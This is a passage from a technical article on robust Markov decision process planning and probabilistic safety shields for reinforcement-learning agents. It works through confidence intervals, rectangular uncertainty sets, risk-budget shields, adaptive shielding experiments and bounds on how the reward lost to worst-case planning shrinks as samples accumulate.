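The table's last two columns contain no zeros because the upper limit stays above zero however many trials pass without a fall. A transition can be possible even if it never appears in the sample. For example, a fall with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials.

This affects even perfectly safe actions. The long route at the depot takes five steps through a corridor with no stairs, but a planner with no prior knowledge of the building must still treat "bottom of the stairs" as a possible next state. If the robot has tried each step 100 times without a fall, the exact upper limit on the fall probability is 0.036 per step. Over five steps, the worst-case fall probability is $1-(1-0.036)^5\approx 0.17$, so the planner would reject the long route under the robot's 10% limit.

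If the robot patrols the building indefinitely, the problem cannot be solved, because any fixed chance of falling at each step, however small, makes an eventual fall certain. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin can land heads at all and 0 if it can't, and no finite series of tails can show which is true. But in a run of limited length, a tiny unseen risk does only limited damage, so more data still help.

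Planners deal with this in two ways. One is to assume that the graph of the MDP, the list of transitions that can occur at all, is known. For example, a floor plan can show that no staircase opens off the corridor even if nobody knows how slippery the floor is. The planner then sets the probabilities of impossible transitions to zero and estimates only the rest, as Galesloot and colleagues do.

A known graph also reduces the number of transitions in the union bound. With 1,000 states and four actions, an unknown graph has four million possible transitions, while a graph with three successors for each state-action pair has 12,000. This makes Hoeffding intervals only about 17% narrower, because their width grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of transitions. Knowing which transitions have zero probability helps much more, because it prevents the adversary from sending the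 robot down nonexistent stairs.

The other way is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the usual test, in which the planner adds up the lower limits for all the outcomes it has seen and rules out any others if the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$. Suppose an action has led to the same state in every trial, with $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\tau=0.05$. The exact lower limit for that state after $n$ trials is $0.025^{1/n}$, which exceeds 0.99 once $n$ reaches 368.

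The test needs far more trials if an action has several outcomes, because each lower limit falls short of the true probability. With two equally likely outcomes, the limits must add up to at least 0.99, which takes almost 39,000 trials. A more direct calculation needs only 368 trials, however many other outcomes there are, because a given transition with a probability of at least 0.01 has less than a 2.5% chance of staying unseen in that many.

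This approach is weak because the data cannot confirm $p_{\min}$. If the planner assumes 0.01 but the true fall probability is 0.001, the robot has a 69% chance of getting through 368 trials without falling. After that many trials without a fall, the planner treats falling as impossible, and the certificate no longer protects against it. A known graph can also be wrong, but an engineer can check it against the building.

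Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields under both assumptions. When the graph was unknown and $p_{\min}$ was given, they could not build a shield until they had enough samples to learn the graph.

### Twenty bad steps in a row

The adversary's effect compounds when a plan has many transitions. Suppose a robot has to cross twenty stretches of floor and gets over each one safely with probability 0.99. It completes the crossing with probability $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$. If the planner has only a lower limit of 0.95 for each probability, the worst case for the whole crossing is $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, so an error of four percentage points at each step becomes an error of 46 points overall. With lower limits of 0.90, the worst case is 0.12.

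Limits of this size are realistic. If the robot has tried each stretch 100 times and fallen once, the exact 95% interval for a single stretch has a lower limit of 0.946. For all twenty intervals to hold at once, $\tau$ must be 0.0025. This lowers the limit to about 0.914, and the guarantee for the whole crossing is then about 0.16. With Hoeffding intervals, the limit is about 0.81 and the guarantee is about 0.014.

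The same amount of data could support a much stronger claim. Testing each of the twenty stretches 100 times takes 2,000 steps. Attempting the whole crossing 100 times takes at most 2,000 steps, since a fall ends an attempt early. If 82 of those attempts succeed, the exact 95% lower limit for the probability of success is about 0.73.

Most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.16 arises because the planner evaluates the crossing as if all twenty survival probabilities were at their lower limits, which is very unlikely. With 95% intervals, the chance that a stretch's lower limit is above its true survival probability is at most 2.5%. The trials of different stretches are independent, so the chance of this happening on all twenty is at most $0.025^{20}$, or about $10^{-32}$. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all twenty are too high by any amount is still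 only about one in a million.

However, separate estimates for every step let the planner evaluate routes that nobody has tried, and there may be millions of those. The 0.73 applies only to the exact route the robot followed in its 100 crossings.

#### Rectangularity

The assumption that lets the adversary do this is rectangularity. An uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair if it has the form

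$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

which means that any choice from one $\mathcal P_{sa}$ can be combined with any choice from the others. It is rectangular by state if $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$. The adversary then makes one choice per state that covers all the actions available there, and choices in different states remain unrelated.

Suppose a robot faces two doors, exactly one of which is jammed, and has time to try only one. If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, the adversary can jam whichever door the robot tries, so the robot has no guarantee of getting through. If the set is rectangular only by state, it can require that one door works. The robot can then pick a door at random and get through with probability 0.5, whichever one is jammed. The best robust policy may therefore have to be random when the set is rectangular only by state, whereas some deterministic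 policy is always optimal when the set is rectangular by state-action pair and only reward matters.

Neither form can express a connection between different states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* argues that this can be very conservative when transition probabilities depend on common causes. In its example, a model of a patient's health, the same genetic and demographic factors influence how the patient moves between many conditions. An error in one estimated probability should then be related to the errors in the others, but a rectangular set treats them as unrelated.

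A common cause can rule out the joint worst case completely. Suppose that a robot crosses twenty bridges, ten with an open drop on the left and ten with one on the right. On each bridge there is a 10% chance of a gust that blows it sideways, and the only unknown is how often gusts blow to the left. If a left gust has probability $w$, the robot survives each of the first ten bridges with probability $1-w$ and each of the others with probability $0.9+w$. Its chance of surviving all twenty is

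$$(1-w)^{10}(0.9+w)^{10},$$

which lies between 0.349 and 0.358 for every $w$ from 0 to 0.1. A rectangular adversary can have all gusts blow left on some bridges and right on the others, so the planner computes a worst case of $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. No wind that fits the description could do this much harm.

Common causes can also make a joint worst case reasonable. If all twenty stretches of floor have the same polish, they may all be equally slippery, and a survival probability of 0.95 on every stretch is then no less plausible than 0.95 on one of them. But the planner could also pool the data from all the stretches. Twenty falls in 2,000 trials give an exact lower limit on survival of about 0.985 per stretch and 0.73 for the whole crossing. The rectangular planner gets only 0.16 because it doesn't use the fact that the stretches are alike.

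#### Why planners still assume it

Rectangularity is still used because it makes the problem solvable. In the robust Bellman equation, once the planner has values for the next states, it can find the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. If the choices of distribution are linked, the one that hurts the agent most in one state may help it in another, so the adversary has to weigh the effects across the whole model, and value iteration on separate states no longer works.

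Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that finding the best robust policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such a problem in a time that stays manageable as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Robust Markov Decision Process* notes that even for a fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case reward reaches a given level is NP-complete. Some uncertainty sets that link different states still allow efficient computation, but they need extra structure.

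Assuming rectangularity is also conservative. If the real uncertainty set links different states, the planner can replace it with a rectangular set that contains it. Any guarantee that holds over the larger set also holds over the original, although the guarantee is looser and the plan may be worse.

### How this changes the plan

Pessimism lowers reward only when it changes the planner's choice. Having few samples can change that choice by making some actions look much worse than others.

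One reason is that some actions have been tried more often than others. Suppose one route succeeds 98% of the time, and the robot has tried it 20 times without a failure. Another succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot has completed it in 900 of 1,000 trials. The exact 95% lower limits are about 0.83 for the first route and 0.88 for the second, so the planner takes the second, and the robot's success rate is eight percentage points lower than it could be. If the robot had tried the second route only 20 times and succeeded 18 times, that route's limit would be about 0.68, and the planner would have correctly chosen the first. The extra trials of the second route improved the guarantee but led to a worse plan.

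Worst-case planning also penalizes long plans more than short ones, because it assumes the worst about every step. The twenty-step crossing succeeds 82% of the time, but with 100 trials per step the planner can guarantee a success rate of only 16%. Suppose the robot could instead take a ferry, a single step that has succeeded in 75 of 100 trials. The lower limit on the ferry's success rate is about 60%, even if its interval has to hold jointly with the other twenty. The planner therefore chooses the ferry, although it has no evidence that the crossing is dangerous. If the ferry's true success rate is 75%, this choice lowers the robot's chance of success by seven percentage points.

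This also explains why the loss is hard to predict from the width of the intervals alone. Wide intervals don't add to the loss if they are on actions that nobody would choose, but even moderate intervals along the best route can make the planner abandon it, especially if the route is long or few people have used it.

### Does the set need to contain the whole model?

Coverage is enough for a valid guarantee, but Petrik and Russell argue that a planner needs less. A set that contains the true model gives a valid lower bound on the reward of every policy at once, whatever values the next states may have, but the planner will use only one policy. Its guarantee is valid as long as the worst-case calculation doesn't overstate that policy's prospects, even if the set misses the true model elsewhere or in a direction that makes no difference.

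A simple example of this excess caution is a single action that leads to one of five states, with fixed values from 1 to 5. The planner was allowed to overestimate the true value 5% of the time, but it never did so in 200 simulated data sets when it used uncertainty sets built to contain the true distribution, whether from Hoeffding-type bounds or from Bayesian estimates. The guarantee for the twenty-step crossing is similarly cautious, since a guarantee of 0.16 for a true probability of 0.82 will almost never turn out to be too high.

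The planner uses the data to choose its policy. This causes no problem with full coverage, because the bound holds for every policy the planner might choose. With a smaller set, the bound must still hold for the chosen policy, even though the planner chose it partly because it looked good on the same data.

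## How a safety threshold turns uncertainty into lost reward

When only reward matters, pessimism does no harm unless it changes which action looks best, but with a violation limit it can do harm even if the planner ranks every action correctly. The planner must keep the worst-case probability of a violation at or below $p$, so every overestimate of risk leaves less of the allowed risk for actions that could earn reward. The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed shows how this happens, because it tracks how much risk the agent may still take.

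### A budget for violations

The planner first samples every state-action pair and computes exact confidence intervals for the transition probabilities. It then works out, for each state $s$, how likely a violation is if the agent acts as safely as possible from there on and the adversary picks the worst probabilities in the intervals. This worst-case bound is $\beta(s)$. It equals 1 in states where a violation has already happened. Everywhere else,

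$$\beta(s)=\min_{a}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\beta(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation with the roles reversed. Because the quantity is a risk, the agent minimises it and the adversary maximises it. A $\beta$ that is somewhat too high also works, but it makes the shield more cautious.

During a run, the agent has a violation budget $y$, which starts at $p$. At each step it chooses a probability $\rho(a)$ for every action. It also chooses the budget $v_a(s')$ that it will have if action $a$ leads to state $s'$. This budget must be at least $\beta(s')$, since the agent could not be sure of staying within anything lower. The shield accepts the choice if

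$$\sum_a \rho(a)\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,v_a(s')\ \le\ y.$$

In other words, the worst-case expected next budget must not exceed the current one.

This rule is enough to keep the agent safe. The average budget over all possible runs starts at $p$ and cannot rise, whatever the adversary does. A run that has broken the requirement has a budget of 1, because $\beta$ is 1 there. If more than a fraction $p$ of runs broke it, the average budget would be above $p$, which is impossible.

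Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. If $\beta$ is exact, a shielded agent can do as well as any policy that is safe under every model in the uncertainty set. The shield therefore makes the agent no more cautious than the intervals already do, and the researchers bound how much reward the agent can lose because of the intervals.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of $p=0.10$ and has to get to the upper floor. A slow lift always takes it there. A ramp is quicker, but the robot has a true probability of 0.10 of sliding off it into a machine room. The safest way out of the machine room has an accident probability of 0.30. On the upper floor, the robot can follow a corridor with an accident probability of 0.02 or take a shortcut over scaffolding with an accident probability of 0.12. The planner knows all these numbers except the probability of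 sliding.

The bound $\beta$ is then 0.02 on the upper floor and 0.30 in the machine room. If the upper limit on the slide probability is $u$, the ramp needs a budget of at least

$$0.30u+0.02(1-u)=0.02+0.28u.$$

After ten slides in 100 trials, $u$ is 0.176 and the ramp needs a budget of 0.069. This is less than 0.10, so the robot may take the ramp every time, with 0.031 to spare. If it adds this amount to the budget of both possible next states, it reaches the upper floor with a budget of 0.051. It can then use the scaffolding in 31% of cases, since $0.02+0.31\times 0.10\approx 0.051$.

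After one slide in ten trials, $u$ is 0.445 and taking the ramp every time would use 0.145, more than the whole budget. The lift uses only 0.02, so the robot can still take the ramp in 64% of runs and the lift in the rest. But this mix uses up the whole budget, so the robot has to stay in the corridor on the upper floor.

The table shows a robot that takes the ramp as often as the shield permits. The observed slide rate is 10% in every row.

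| Slides / trials | Upper limit $u$ | Budget the ramp needs | Share of runs on the ramp | Budget on the upper floor | Share on the scaffolding | True accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 | 0.445 | 0.145 | 64% | 0.020 | 0% | 3.8% |
| 2 / 20 | 0.317 | 0.109 | 90% | 0.020 | 0% | 4.5% |
| 10 / 100 | 0.176 | 0.069 | 100% | 0.051 | 31% | 7.6% |
| 100 / 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 100% | 0.066 | 46% | 9.0% |
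| Probability known | 0.100 | 0.048 | 100% | 0.072 | 52% | 9.5% |

The planner ranks the options correctly in every row. The robot loses reward because the ramp uses up the robot's budget faster than it should, leaving less for later choices. Uncertainty about one option can therefore limit the use of another. After 100 trials, uncertainty about the ramp no longer affects how often the robot uses the ramp, but it does keep the robot off the scaffolding.

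Even when the slide probability is known, the robot doesn't use its full 10%, because it assigns some of the spare budget to the machine room, where the extra is of no use. After 100 trials, putting all the spare budget on the upper floor would raise the share on the scaffolding from 31% to 37%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same simplification in their experiments. Their program adds an equal amount to every next state, up to the maximum of 1, and uses the same division for all actions instead of searching for the best one.

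### When no shield exists

Reward can also disappear all at once. The construction requires $\beta$ at the starting state to be at most $p$. If it is higher, even the safest policy breaks the limit under some model in the uncertainty set, so the shield cannot permit anything.

If the lift is out of order, the robot's safest plan is to take the ramp and then the corridor. The true accident probability of this plan is 0.048, less than half the limit. After two slides in 20 trials, its worst-case probability is 0.109, which is over the limit, so no shield exists. After three slides in 30 trials, $u$ falls to 0.265 and the worst case to 0.094, so the robot can start work.

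How soon this happens depends on the safest policy rather than the most rewarding one. The safety margin, $\kappa$, is the difference between $p$ and the safest policy's worst-case risk. With the lift working, the robot has a margin of 0.08 however little data it has about the ramp. Without the lift, its margin would be 0.052 even with perfect knowledge, and wide intervals can easily reduce that to zero.

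### The 2026 experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated environments. The table lists what counted as a violation in each, the required probability of avoiding one, and the number of states the shield had to handle.

| Environment | Violation | Required probability of safety | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast download more than 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
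| Media streaming, alternative | A randomly changing danger level rises above 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Colour-bomb gridworld | Entering a cell with a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Colour-bomb gridworld, timed | After a bomb, not spending two steps in a row with a medic within about ten steps | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | The ghost catches Pacman | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, but one move in ten goes wrong | 0.5 | 4,624 |

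The state counts are manageable because the shield ignores whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pacman, for example, the coins can be in up to $2^{28}$ configurations, but the shield needs only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

The reference agent had a shield computed from the true transition probabilities. The other agents had shields computed from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One of these shields used point estimates, and two used uncertainty sets with 95% confidence, one with a known transition graph and one with a learned graph.

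The paper's plots show the same pattern as the table for the ramp. When samples were few, the robust shields lowered reward. Their satisfaction rate (the share of evaluation runs without a violation) was well above the requirement, so the agents were taking less risk than they were allowed. As samples accumulated, the agents' rewards rose close to the reference.

The safety limit in Slippery Pacman was very loose, allowing the ghost to catch Pacman in half of all runs, but small samples still left the planner without any shield. Evidently, a loose limit doesn't guarantee a usable safety margin when worst-case errors compound over many moves.

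The first version of media streaming is a poor test of the effect of uncertainty, because a violation depends only on how often the agent has used the fast download, which it can count. If the transition graph is known, errors in the estimated probabilities cannot change the risk, so the robust shield should be as permissive with 10 samples as with 20,000. The researchers describe the other version as the one with random safety dynamics.

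#### What the satisfaction rates can show

Even if all 15 evaluation episodes behind a satisfaction rate are free of violations, the exact 95% lower limit on the true rate is only 0.78. Pooling three seeds gives 45 episodes and, at best, a lower limit of 0.92. To confirm a requirement of 0.95 in this way takes 72 clean episodes, and a requirement of 0.99 takes 368. (The plots average the rates over training, so a plotted point may draw on more episodes, but these come from policies that were still changing.)

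In Pacman, an agent that broke the requirement in 10% of runs, twice the permitted rate, would have a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. In the timed gridworld, an agent with a 5% violation rate, five times the permitted rate, would have a 46% chance. The evidence is better for the four environments with a requirement of 0.5, where 12 episodes without a violation out of 15 are enough to put the lower limit above 0.5.

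The small number of episodes also affects the case against point-estimate shields, whose agents often missed the required safety level. A policy with exactly a 95% chance of satisfying the Pacman requirement would show a rate below 95% in about 39% of samples of 45 episodes. A single result just below 95% is therefore weak evidence, and the finding that point-estimate shields are unsafe rests on their falling short repeatedly, at several sample sizes.

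The safety of the robust shields depends on a proof, so the episodes mainly serve to catch programming errors. Three seeds are also too few to test the 95% confidence level. If one learned model in 20 did not contain the true one, three seeds would include such a model only about 14% of the time. The experiments are more informative about reward. The gap between robust and reference agents closes, as expected from the theory.

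#### The need for a simulator

Collecting the samples requires a simulator that the planner can start in any state with any action. The colour-bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so 20,000 samples per state-action pair means 22.5 million simulated steps. This takes little compute, but with a physical robot, someone would have to place the robot at the edge of the stairs thousands of times and record how often it fell.

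The need for a simulator that can start from any state also limits when the loss matters. If simulated steps take little time or money, the planner can take more samples until the loss is negligible. Samples are scarce when each step is slow or expensive, but such a simulator is then less likely to exist. The guarantee also covers only the simulator's own transition probabilities. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, more samples from the simulator will not reveal the difference.

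### Shields with a fixed list of permitted actions

A simpler kind of shield has no budget. It lists the permitted actions for each state, and the agent may choose freely among them. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) developed this idea for models with known probabilities. Its method searches for lists that block as little as possible but still ensure that every policy following them meets the requirement. The paper proves that finding the best lists is NP-hard.

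*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the method to interval MDPs, so that the requirement holds for every permitted policy and every model in the uncertainty set. In its example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action gets there directly with probability 0.78. A medium action is less risky per step, but the robot has to use it twice. If every probability is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, only the fast action is permitted, with a worst case of 0.68. If the uncertainty is reduced to 0.05, or the requirement to 0.60, both actions are permitted. The medium action is excluded first, despite its lower risk per step, because the adversary can reduce its chance of success twice.

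A fixed list gives up more reward than a budget does. In the two-route example, where the safety threshold was 0.05, a list has to exclude the short route until the upper limit on that route's estimated risk falls below 0.05. After 200 trials, the robot lost 0.40 in reward because of this exclusion, but it would have lost 0.003 by mixing the routes, which a budget shield permits.

Lists also have trouble with actions that are acceptable separately but not together. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this problem is not limited to lists. Suppose that a robot is sent at random to the east or west wing of a building with equal probability, that each wing has a safe exit and one that always leads to an accident, and that the probability of an accident must not exceed 0.5. A robot that uses the bad exit in only one wing is within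 the limit, but a robot that uses it in both always has an accident. When the robot heads for the bad exit in the east wing, a shield that observes only the current run cannot determine what the robot would have done in the west. The shield must therefore either interfere with some safe policies or let an unsafe one through.

The budget shield avoids the problem because the agent divides the risk budget between the east and west wings before it knows which one it will enter. It can split the budget or assign all of it to one wing. Either way, the shield then has a record of how much risk the agent has reserved for the other wing.

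A shield that doesn't commit in advance to which risks it will permit can be very restrictive, even if it has the true probabilities. Heck and colleagues tested a "pessimistic" shield, which assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever the current run didn't go. It permitted no more than a classical shield that blocks all avoidable risk. They propose shields that commit to some risky choices in advance and permit those consistently. In the building, such a shield could always permit the bad exit in the east wing and never in the west. These shields are safe and more permissive, but constructing a good one can require a large record of past runs.

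It is less clear how much reward an agent loses in practice when it is restricted to a list. Huynh and colleagues report that their lists kept between 67% and more than 99% of the available choices in four benchmark domains. But this measure counts every action equally, so a long list can still lack the action that earns the most. They also didn't learn their intervals from data, so their results don't show how the lists grow with the sample size. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call an earlier list-based shield for interval MDPs overly conservative, but their experiments don't compare against any such shield.

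Computing time also matters, and it is hard to predict from the number of states. Huynh and colleagues' faster formulation took about three seconds for a model with 113,036 states but 43 minutes for one with 567.

#### Testing each state separately

Many practical shields, including the one by Galesloot and colleagues, avoid this computation by checking each action separately against a risk threshold. This check doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken. Suppose that at every step the robot can take an action with a 4% chance of an accident, and that it could always stop taking risks afterwards. Each of these actions passes a 5% threshold, but after 20 of them the probability of an accident is about 56%.

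The test also places a stricter requirement on the data than a budget shield does. A budget shield exists if the safest policy meets the limit from the starting state, but Galesloot and colleagues assume that every state has an action that passes the test. Where no action passes, their program permits the actions closest to the threshold, so the agent can always act but loses the guarantee in those states.

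Their results show that caution can raise reward when data sets are small. When they combined the shield with methods that improve on an existing policy, the shielded versions received more reward than the unshielded ones. In all four of their benchmarks, unsafe states carry a negative reward, so avoiding them directly increases the total. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agents reached the goal with little data, but the shielded agents learned to stay out of the holes, while the unshielded agents' policies included unsafe actions.

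### Learning the model while acting

Without a simulator that can start in any state, the agent has to gather data by acting. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield for this case. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and every episode begins in the same state. The program counts transitions as the agent acts, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the model and recomputes the shield. The shield applies the state-by-state test with a 5% threshold, looking 100 steps ahead. Its fallback rule permits actions within one percentage point of the safest one.

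Early caution can then perpetuate itself. An untried action has a wide interval, so a robust shield blocks it. The agent then gathers no data about the action, and the interval stays wide. With a simulator that samples every pair equally, the loss shrinks as data accumulate. But a shielded agent may collect thousands of episodes on the one route the shield permits and learn nothing about a better one.

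As a remedy, the researchers give the agent a 5% chance at each step of taking a random action, even one that the shield blocks. This made no significant difference to the reward in some of the five test environments. In two others, agents that explored only within the shield missed more promising routes.

The experiments covered 21 configurations with 100 repetitions each. A model checker used the true probabilities to compute how often the final policies were unsafe, so these figures don't have the sampling noise of a 15-episode test.

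In the "gravity" environment, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. With the adaptive shield, the final policies earned 8.27 on average and were unsafe in 3.9% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, they earned 19.86 and were unsafe in 4.5%. The difference of 11.6 is a rough measure of the reward the agent lost by having to learn the model. An agent without a shield earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

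The loss also depends on how often the program updates the shield. Each cell of the table gives the average reward of the final policies and the share of unsafe episodes. In "antlion", an ant must get past a predator, and in "sinkholes", the agent must reach goals without falling into holes.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 78.71 / 5.4% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
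| 500 | −10.46 / 11.0% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 2.95 / 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 / 4.5% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 6.17 / 3.7% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 11.02 / 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 / 4.0% | 57.93 / 3.6% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In the gravity environment, updating the shield later led to much higher rewards. A likely reason is that an early update builds the shield from very little data, and the agent must then follow its restrictions. The sinkholes environment showed nearly the opposite pattern, and no update interval was best in every environment.

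The final policies sometimes exceed the 5% threshold. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. According to the researchers, the agent settles early on an imperfect route, which then looks safer than less explored alternatives, so the shield keeps the agent on it. The shield can also fail when it doesn't look far enough ahead. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

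#### Is the agent safe while it collects data?

The adaptive shield gives no guarantee during training. The random actions alone prevent one, because the shield doesn't check them. An aircraft episode lasts 20 steps, so about 64% of these episodes contain at least one unchecked action. The first shield, computed before there is any data, is based only on the environment's graph. In most of the environments, it had to rely on the fallback rule until the first update.

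The default intervals also lack a finite-sample guarantee. The researchers also tried Hoeffding intervals, which have one, but these need more data, and the resulting shield was sometimes still too imprecise to be useful. The program also recomputes them at every update with the full error allowance, the practice that Kueffner and colleagues warn against.

In practice, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training in most environments as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity, even though they received a penalty for each violation.

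Heck and colleagues describe an adaptive shield that is safe throughout. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. When the agent proposes a riskier one, the shield blocks it at first and checks whether permitting it later would keep every possible policy within the limit. If so, it permits the action from the next episode on, because updating the shield mid-episode can let unsafe policies through. However, the check requires the true transition probabilities, which an agent that learns by acting doesn't have.

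## How fast the loss shrinks as samples accumulate

More data narrow the uncertainty set and usually reduce the reward lost to worst-case planning. When only reward matters, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the loss $C(n)$, and halving this bound takes four times as many samples. With a safety limit, the number of samples needed also depends on the safety margin, and a narrow margin can increase it a hundredfold or more.

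### A bound for planning without a safety limit

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the state and the action, and is known to the planner. A policy's expected return then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The model error, $\eta$, is the largest total variation distance between the true transition probabilities and any member of the uncertainty set. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, or equivalently, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

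Take any policy, the true model $P$ and some other model $Q$ from the set. Let $V_P(s)$ and $V_Q(s)$ be the policy's expected returns from state $s$ in the two models, and let $P_s$ and $Q_s$ be the distributions of the next state. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$V_P(s)-V_Q(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s')\bigl[V_P(s')-V_Q(s')\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P_s(s')-Q_s(s')\bigr]V_Q(s').$$

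Let $D$ be the largest difference between $V_P$ and $V_Q$ in any state. The first term on the right is at most $\gamma D$. The second is at most $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, because the two distributions disagree about at most $\eta$ of the probability and no two values differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. So $D\le\gamma D+\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

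This is the simulation lemma, a standard result. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a similar proof. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. One factor arises because one wrong transition can change all later reward, and the other because such errors can occur at every step.

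Without a safety limit, every policy is allowed. Under coverage, $C(n)$ is then at most the true value of the best policy minus its certified value, as shown earlier. The certified value is the policy's value under some model in the set, so

$$C(n)\le\frac{\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $90\eta$ and the highest possible return is 10, so the bound is informative only once $\eta$ is below about 0.11.

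To connect $\eta$ with the number of samples, take the uncertainty set that contains every distribution within an L1 distance $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies. Any two members are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, which is a total variation distance of $\epsilon$. If the true distribution is a member, the formula for $\epsilon$ from the discussion of interval widths gives

$$\eta\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^m-2}{\tau}},$$

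where $m$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\tau$ is the error allowance for one distribution. Only $n$ changes as data accumulate, so the bound on the loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving it takes four times the data, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times.

#### A tighter version

The simulation lemma can give a bound larger than the highest possible return because it counts the same reward as lost more than once. A better calculation compares whole runs. Two models that differ by at most $\eta$ per step can share their random draws in such a way that they produce the same next state with probability at least $1-\eta$. After $t$ steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least $(1-\eta)^t$, so the values differ by at most

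$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[1-(1-\eta)^t\bigr]=\frac{\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\eta)}.$$

This bound is exact in some environments. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, but in the worst model it breaks down with probability $\eta$ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. The difference between the two values is then exactly the expression above. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also presents a bound that is tight, including its constants, and that grows less than proportionally with the transition error.

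The table applies both bounds to a model with 10,000 state-action pairs, two outcomes for each pair, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Samples per state-action pair | Largest possible $\eta$ | Simulation lemma | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.508 | 45.7 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.036 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 80,000 | 0.018 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

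The two bounds agree when $\eta$ is small, so the tighter one doesn't change the rate. Even with 20,000 samples per pair, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most about a quarter of the highest possible return.

The loss can shrink faster if the environment is nearly deterministic. If an action has never had its second outcome, the exact upper limit on that outcome's probability falls as $1/n$, so halving the bound takes only twice the data. If no action in the model has had its second outcome, $\eta$ is about 0.013 after 1,000 samples, and the simulation lemma gives a bound of 1.2 instead of 14.5.

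No method can improve on $1/\sqrt n$ in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) cites the known rate for planning without constraints. A planner needs $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do this with fewer in every environment. Solving the simulation lemma for $n$ replaces $(1-\gamma)^3$ with $(1-\gamma)^4$, which means ten times as many samples when $\gamma=0.9$.

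### Why the actual loss can fall in steps

Caution lowers reward only when it changes the planner's choice. The actual loss can therefore stay the same over a wide range of sample sizes and then drop to zero, even though the bound on it falls smoothly.

Suppose a robot can do a job by a method that always earns 0.6, or by a shortcut that succeeds with probability 0.7 and then earns 1. There is no safety limit. The robust planner takes the shortcut once the lower limit of its 95% Hoeffding interval is above 0.6. If the observed success rate is exactly 0.7, it switches after 185 trials. The loss is 0.1 until then and zero afterwards. The interval is still about 0.2 wide at the switch, so the bound on the loss is about 0.2 even though the actual loss is already zero.

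The observed success rate varies across possible data sets, so averaging over them smooths out the step. After 50 trials, the planner takes the shortcut in about 8% of data sets, and the average loss is 0.092. The average loss falls to 0.05 after 185 trials and to just under 0.01 after 400.

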